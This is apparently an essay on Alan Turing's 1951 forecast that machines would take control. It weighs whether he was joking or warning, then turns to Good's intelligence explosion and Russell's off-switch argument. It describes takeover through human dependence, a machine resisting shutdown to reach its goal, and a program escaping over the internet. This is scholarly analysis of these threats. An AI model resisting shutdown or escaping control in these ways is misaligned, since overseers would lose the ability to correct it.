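When Turing said in the second talk that there is "no question of the machines dying", he presumably meant that machines do not age as people do. People could still turn off the power, as he had suggested in May, but that would help only if they knew when to do it and could manage without the machines. Turing himself said in May that people should not always expect to know what the computer is going to do, so they might miss the strategic moment. And a country that relied on machines for its food, money and medicine could turn them off only by accepting a disaster. The switch therefore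 protects people much better against a machine that rebels early, while they can still manage without it, than against dependence.

The two endings are therefore compatible. In May Turing considers what people would lose if they kept control, and in the other talk he says they should expect to lose control as well. Gonçalves instead thinks the first passage is about whether anything could surpass human beings, and the second about whether building such machines would be sensible. Turing raises the second question when he proposes to look at the consequences, but he doesn't say whether people should build the machines anyway, whether anyone would be hurt, or how long the takeover would take. He also doesn't mention that in Butler's novel the takeover is only a professor's forecast, or that the Erewhonians prevented it by smashing their machines.

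### The discussion of January 1952

Turing spoke about thinking machines on the Third Programme once more, in "Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said to Think?" The BBC recorded the discussion on 10 January 1952 and broadcast it on 14 and 23 January. Newman and Geoffrey Jefferson, the surgeon who had opposed Turing in 1949, also took part, and the Cambridge philosopher Richard Braithwaite chaired. According to Proudfoot's article in IEEE Spectrum, all four read from prepared scripts, and about 100,000 people listened. One listener called the programme "a pure gem", while another thought it sad to hear such learned men wasting forty-five minutes.

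Turing changed the rules of his imitation game for the occasion, replacing the single interrogator with a jury, as Copeland explains in his introduction to *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?* Each jury judges many times, and sometimes it is dealing with a man instead of a machine. For the machine to pass, a considerable proportion of the jury "must be taken in by the pretence". Its programmers may give it all sorts of tricks to make it seem more human, and the jury may ask whatever it likes.

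Turing also suggested that a machine might develop emotions like ours, as "a sort of by-product of genuine teaching". In 1949 Jefferson had said that no mechanism could be angry when it failed to get what it wanted. If Turing was right, a machine could learn anger through teaching, without anybody intending it. A machine that resented being thwarted would have a motive for taking control, which Turing hadn't given machines in his lecture to the '51 Society. He didn't make that connection, and the four men kept to the question in their title.

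Newman remarked that it would be a long time before a machine stood any chance in the game with "no questions barred". Turing agreed and said "at least 100 years". This sounds much more cautious than his 1950 estimate of fifty years for a five-minute game, or his May 1951 forecast for the end of the century.

IEEE Spectrum calls it a modern myth that Turing expected a machine to pass his test around the beginning of the twenty-first century, and says his actual forecast was a hundred years. That was his forecast for the jury game, with its unlimited questions, but his forecast in May was close to the supposed myth. He may have grown more cautious in the eight months between the two broadcasts, or he may have considered the jury game a much harder test.

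A machine would not have to pass for a human being before it could outstrip us. It might plan, calculate and invent far better than people do and still be unable to answer a juror's questions about its childhood convincingly. The hundred years, taken with the remark about the next millennium, therefore do not limit a takeover to the period between about 2052 and 2951.

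## Whether Turing was warning, joking or hoping

Sara Turing recalls in her biography of her son, *Alan M. Turing* (centenary edition, 2012), that her non-expert friends found the discussion of January 1952 most amusing. Turing was often funny about thinking machines, so it is hard to tell how he meant his remark that people should expect the machines to take control. Commentators have read it as a joke, satire, a scientist's recklessness and a plain warning.

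Turing's friends found it hard to separate his jokes from what he meant seriously. Denis Williams, a mathematician who knew him at King's College, Cambridge, wrote that with Turing "jest and earnestness were often closely intermingled". In the same passage, which Gonçalves quotes, Williams remembers a scheme for faking prehistoric cave paintings that Turing had worked out in mock-serious detail. The logician Robin Gandy recalled Turing reading parts of his 1950 paper aloud, always smiling and sometimes giggling. But Gandy, whom Copeland quotes in his introduction to the paper, also said that Turing meant it less as philosophy than as "propaganda", to make people take intelligent computers seriously.

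Turing nearly admits this himself. *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment* (Gonçalves, 2024) points out that Turing described two paragraphs of his own paper as "recitations tending to produce belief" rather than convincing arguments.

If Turing was making propaganda for thinking machines, the remark about control is rather odd, because telling people that machines will end up in charge is unlikely to win them over. Perhaps he expected his listeners to laugh. Or perhaps he believed it and said so anyway, since Williams also remembered that everything had to "ring true" for Turing.

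### Mocking a panic

In *The Essential Turing*, Copeland spends only a few lines on the end of the Manchester lecture. He calls it a vision of the future that is "now hackneyed", and adds, "No doubt this is comic-strip stuff." Gonçalves takes him to be suggesting that Turing's remarks are childish comedy. But Copeland may have been judging only the idea, not Turing's sincerity. People can sincerely believe things that belong in a comic strip, and this idea may have become hackneyed by 2004 through repetition since 1951.

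The idea that machines might take control was not new in 1951. *Alan Turing and evil Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a post on Oxford University Press' blog, quotes newspapers of the time that predicted "the controlled monster" would become "the monster in control" and people would become "degenerate serfs". The press found the pilot version of Turing's ACE almost as frightening as the atom bomb. Some of the excitement went back to October 1946, when Viscount Mountbatten told radio engineers that a "revolution of the mind" was coming, with machines that could play mediocre chess. According to Gonçalves, Mountbatten got his information from the National Physical Laboratory, particularly from Turing's own forecasts, so Turing had indirectly helped to start the panic.

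In a 2015 essay that Gonçalves quotes, Diane Proudfoot calls Turing's response to fears of machines taking control "gentle mockery". She thinks the humour had "a serious edge", because Turing "seemed almost to welcome" a humiliating lesson for the human race.

At least one listener in 1951 seems to have heard something similar. In the review that Jones quotes, Martin Armstrong attributes the question "where would we be?" to the many people who, Turing said, disliked the idea of a thinking machine. In *Can Digital Computers Think?* it is less clear who is asking. Turing raises the question while explaining why the idea is unpleasant, but he doesn't attribute it to anyone and goes straight on to what "we" should feel.

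Turing's comparison of machines with the pig and the rat is the funniest part of that talk, and it counts against the view that he was only mocking. If he had wanted to show that fearing machines is silly, he could have stopped there. Instead he adds that "this new danger is much closer". However, he says only that the danger "can give us anxiety", which is a little weaker than saying that people ought to be anxious.

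### A satire on intellectuals

Gonçalves thinks Turing was serious and that Proudfoot has mistaken Turing's target. He believes Turing was laughing at intellectuals who would give up independent thought to keep their power, and that Turing hoped machines would one day do their work and turn them into ordinary people. Gonçalves bases his view of Turing on a letter Geoffrey Jefferson wrote to Sara Turing after her son's death, in which Jefferson called Turing "a sort of scientific Shelley". The poet Percy Shelley was a political radical, and in his verse drama *Prometheus Unbound* the hero frees himself from a tyrannical god and begins a bloodless revolution.

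The events of 1946 give this reading some support. A week after Mountbatten's speech, Douglas Hartree wrote to *The Times* that computing machines could do only what people told them to do. Sir Charles Darwin, Turing's director, followed with a letter saying that the machines would "in no way replace thought". Three months later Turing told the London Mathematical Society that experts might protect their jobs with gibberish. Hodges and Gonçalves both connect this remark with Darwin's letter, so Turing may have been answering his own employer in public. He teased intellectuals again in 1948, 1950 and the Manchester lecture.

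Gonçalves has more trouble explaining the remark about control. Turing says that people would feel humbled "as a species" and that machines would outstrip "our feeble powers", phrases that apply to people in general, not only to professors. Gonçalves also suggests that machines taught by individuals, rather than by companies or states, would spread power more evenly. His best evidence for individual owners is a joke that Max Newman remembered, in which people repeat the funny things their machine said that morning, as parents do with a small boy. But if machines took control, nobody else would gain the power that professors lost.

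In 1947 the "very real danger" Turing described was that experts would obstruct the machines, as Gonçalves explains well. By May 1951 the danger he described was that machines might supersede us.

Gonçalves comes closer to the phrase "as a species" in a later article, *Passed the Turing Test* (2024). He describes Turing's vision as partly a warning against anthropocentrism and humanity's "over-dominant place in nature". That would be a warning about human pride rather than machines.

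### Turing as Frankenstein

Wolfe Mays, a philosopher at Manchester who had attended the seminars of 1949, found nothing to laugh at. By his own account, the editor of *Mind* asked him for a reply to Turing's 1950 paper and then rejected it as too polemical. In the version that he published in 1952, Mays complained about the "Frankenstein nature" of the machine-mind and used the phrase "mechanical necromancer". He proposed calling such devices robots, after Čapek, because they would copy what people do outwardly and have no inner life. (Čapek had spent part of 1935 protesting against almost exactly this use of the word.)

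Mays objected to saying that a machine thinks. He did not accuse Turing of building something dangerous. He was also answering the 1950 paper, so he tells us little about the 1951 talks.

In his 1983 biography, Andrew Hodges agreed with Jefferson that there was a Shelley in Turing, but he also saw a Frankenstein, "the proud irresponsibility of pure science, concentrated in a single person". Gonçalves replies that Frankenstein abandoned his creature without any upbringing, whereas Turing wanted to educate his machines. Turing was also open about his beliefs, writing in 1950 that concealing them served no useful purpose.

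This defence only partly succeeds. Education would make a machine more capable, but Turing never says it would make the machine safe, and he doesn't have the schoolmaster teach it how to treat people. The power switch is the only precaution he mentions against machines taking control, and he doesn't recommend it. Norbert Wiener, who was alarmed, had refused to share his wartime work with a missile researcher. Turing didn't change his own research out of any similar alarm. After 1951 he worked mostly on how patterns form in living things, though Hodges's website, *The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook*, also mentions an article on chess-playing computers.

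Hodges is right that this was irresponsible if Turing expected machines to take control within his lifetime. If he expected it to take centuries, he could reasonably leave the precautions to people who would know what the machines were like.

Other readers, by contrast, think Turing saw the danger. The AI researcher Drew McDermott wrote in 2007 that "Turing was his own Mary Shelley", comparing him to the novelist who wrote Frankenstein.

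### Possible, likely, bad

Part of the disagreement comes from treating three questions as one: whether Turing thought machines could take control, whether he thought they would, and whether he minded the prospect. He may have thought it possible without expecting it, or expected it without minding very much.

There is good evidence that Turing thought machines could rival people. Around June 1951 he wrote to Beatrice Worsley, a computer scientist who was interested in how brains differ from computers. He told her she would not find any essential difference in the behaviour of neurons. If what we know about a neuron amounts to a description of a random process, a large and fast enough computer can calculate random samples of what a network of neurons would do. It could not predict what one particular brain would do, but it could behave as a brain might. This also weakens Eddington's objection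 from quantum mechanics, because a machine does not have to predict anybody to think. Turing concluded that any attempt to draw a "sharp line" between brain and machine would fail. He wrote that the result would never be a man, but would "just be another species of the thinking genus".

Turing wrote this letter to answer a colleague's technical question, with no audience to tease or frighten, and he still described the machines as a species. It is therefore hard to treat the rival species in his talks as a joke. However, the part of the letter that Gonçalves prints contains nothing about control.

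The letter is also where Turing sounds most doubtful that anyone will build a thinking machine. He writes that it would probably need far more storage than existed, "possibly more than we shall ever have", and that even with enough storage, people might never find the right program. In the Manchester lecture he says that we should have to expect the machines to take control, but only after assuming that people can build them. He is therefore fairly confident that such machines would take control, but much less confident that anyone will build them.

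A forecast based on this has to multiply the chance that the machines will ever exist by the chance that they will take control if they do. If the first is 50 per cent and the second is 80 per cent, the forecast is 40 per cent. Turing gave neither number. Anyone who quotes only his last sentence leaves out the first chance, which in this example would raise the forecast to 80 per cent.

Whether Turing thought machine control would be bad is the hardest question to settle. He uses the words "danger", "humiliation" and "unpleasant" in the May talk, and nothing in either talk suggests that he looked forward to machine rule. In 1950 he hoped machines would "compete" with men in intellectual fields, which does not imply that he wanted them to take control. But he never says that people should not build the machines, and he tells intellectuals that they will have plenty to do. He seems to have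 enjoyed the blow to human pride and given little thought to what else people might lose.

Turing's remark was therefore probably a forecast that he believed, but only on a condition he was not sure anyone would meet, and that he delivered as teasingly as he could. He gave no advice about avoiding the outcome, so the remark is a warning only in the sense that any forecast of something unwelcome is one.

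### Good's ultraintelligent machine

I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on German codes at Bletchley Park, defined an ultraintelligent machine in "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine" (1965) as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any man, however clever. In *Should we be afraid of AI?*, the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who thinks true AI "utterly implausible", dates the fear of such machines to this definition. The fear is at least fourteen years older, since in 1951 Turing had described machines that outstrip us and take control, and newspapers had printed cruder versions before that.

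Good did add the argument that designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Turing's Manchester lecture describes machines improving by talking to each other, but not designing their successors.

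Turing had come close to Good's idea of an intelligence explosion in 1950. He wrote that a machine could help to make up its own programs and, by watching the results of its behaviour, change them to achieve some purpose more effectively. He called these "possibilities of the near future, rather than Utopian dreams". (Gonçalves applies the phrase to a much longer list of abilities, including falling in love, but Turing wrote it about programs that improve themselves.) In the same paper, in a passage that Gonçalves quotes, he compared a mind to an atomic pile. Below a critical size, a neutron that enters the pile causes a disturbance that dies away. Above it, the disturbance grows until it destroys the pile. Turing asked whether one idea might set off others in a machine in the same way. Good's explosion has the same form, though it involves one machine building the next. The two men may have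 discussed these ideas during the war.

The comparison with a pile shows that Good was too confident when he wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Suppose the first machine's work makes the next one 10 points better on some scale, and each later gain is half the size of the one before. The gains are 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, and they never add up to more than 20. If each gain is instead a fifth larger than the last, the gains grow until something else stops them, such as a shortage of materials or electricity. Good showed that machines could contribute to their own improvement, but not that each improvement would make the next one easier to find.

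Good also added that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". This relies on the machine for control, where Turing had relied on a person with a switch. The condition is circular, because people would have to know that the machine was docile before they could trust its advice about keeping it docile.

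I. J. Good's "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine" (1965) opens by claiming that the survival of man depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. According to James Barrat's *Our Final Invention* (2013), Good changed his mind in old age and wrote in 1998 that "survival" should perhaps read "extinction".

### Russell and the power switch

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, quotes both of Turing's talks in *Human Compatible* (2019) and correctly distinguishes between them. He treats them as early statements of what he calls the gorilla problem. Gorillas now survive only if humans let them, because humans became more intelligent than they did, and people who build machines more intelligent than themselves may put themselves in the same position.

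Russell then explains why he doubts that turning off the power would work. A machine with a fixed goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off, even if nobody gave it a wish to survive, because a robot sent to fetch coffee can't fetch it once it is switched off. Turing left out this motive, which doesn't require a machine to want anything for itself. Butler had not explained how a machine would come to have such wants, and Čapek's explanation, Gall's changes to the robots' physiology, works only for robots made of living matter.

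He proposes building machines that are uncertain about what people want. In one of his examples, a robot is thinking of booking a hotel for its owner and reckons that the booking is worth something between −40 and +60 to her, with every value equally likely. If it books at once, the average result is +10. If it switches itself off, the result is 0. It can also tell her the plan and let her switch it off if she dislikes it. There is a 40 per cent chance that she does, which gives 0, and a 60 per cent chance that she doesn't, in which case the booking is worth +30 on average. The expected result is

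0.6 × 30 = 18.

So the robot does best by leaving her in control of the switch. It benefits only because it is uncertain what she wants, since a robot that already knew would gain nothing by asking. The example also assumes that she judges the plan correctly. If she often turned down bookings that would have pleased her, the robot might do better to ignore her. Even a working switch doesn't help people who can no longer manage without the machine, and this dependence is the route to control that Turing took from Butler.

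### Half-quotations

Turing's nephew Dermot Turing also thinks that pulling out the plug will fail, but for a different reason. Information Age's *Alan Turing's nephew issues warning about artificial intelligence* reports his argument that a superintelligent program would spread itself over the internet as soon as it existed, so there would be no single plug to pull. The article quotes his uncle's sentence about expecting the machines to take control, but ends it at "control". In the lecture Turing goes on, "in the way that is mentioned in Samuel Butler's 'Erewhon'". Without those words the sentence seems to support the nephew's picture of a sudden escape, but Butler's machines do not escape. The article also misquotes Turing's 1949 remark to *The Times* that machines would "compete on equal terms" with the human intellect, printing "compute" for "compete".

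Russell quotes the BBC talk accurately, but he leaves out Turing's remarks about the pig and the rat and shortens the end so that the new danger "is certainly something which can give us anxiety". The missing words include Turing's estimate that the danger lies within the next thousand years and his description of it as "remote but not astronomically remote".

The post on Oxford University Press's blog quotes Turing selectively to the opposite effect. It calls him "a voice of sanity" who satirised both alarmists and utopians, and says that Russell and others today resemble the people he mocked. As evidence, it reports that Turing called the prospect of machines superseding humans "remote", but it omits the rest of the sentence, where he adds that the prospect is "not astronomically remote" and can give us "anxiety".

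The post also merges two separate talks. Turing cited *Erewhon* in the Manchester lecture and made the remark about the pig and the rat in the broadcast, where he doesn't mention Butler. The post presents the citation as a signal of irony, followed by the remark. It also describes him defending us against "hostile intelligences" by turning off the power, but these don't appear in his text. Turing may still have been smiling when he cited a comic novel for his forecast, which is a reason to doubt how solemn he was but doesn't make him a sceptic.

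The critic's argument about authority is stronger. Turing had never seen a machine that could learn much, he devoted only three sentences to the takeover, and his reputation in mathematics doesn't make those sentences more likely to be true. But this applies to everyone who quotes him, including people who do so to reassure others. The post relies on his 1952 statement that no machine would pass his test for at least a hundred years, and says that progress since then gives no reason to doubt it. Six years after the post appeared, Gonçalves argued that language models had passed the test in the sense that mattered to Turing, because they learn what they can do instead of following a script. Turing's jury might have been harder to convince, since it could ask any question.

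The post ends by arguing that it is too early to plan, since nobody worries about space travel just because astronauts might one day bring back incurable diseases from distant solar systems. But NASA kept the first men to return from the moon in quarantine for about three weeks in case they had brought something back, although hardly anyone thought it likely. Russell answers this kind of argument by saying that if an asteroid were due to hit the earth in fifty years, nobody would say it was too soon to think about it. He is right that a distant date is no reason to wait if the preparations may take just as long. But astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path, while neither Turing nor Russell could calculate when machines would take control, or whether they would.
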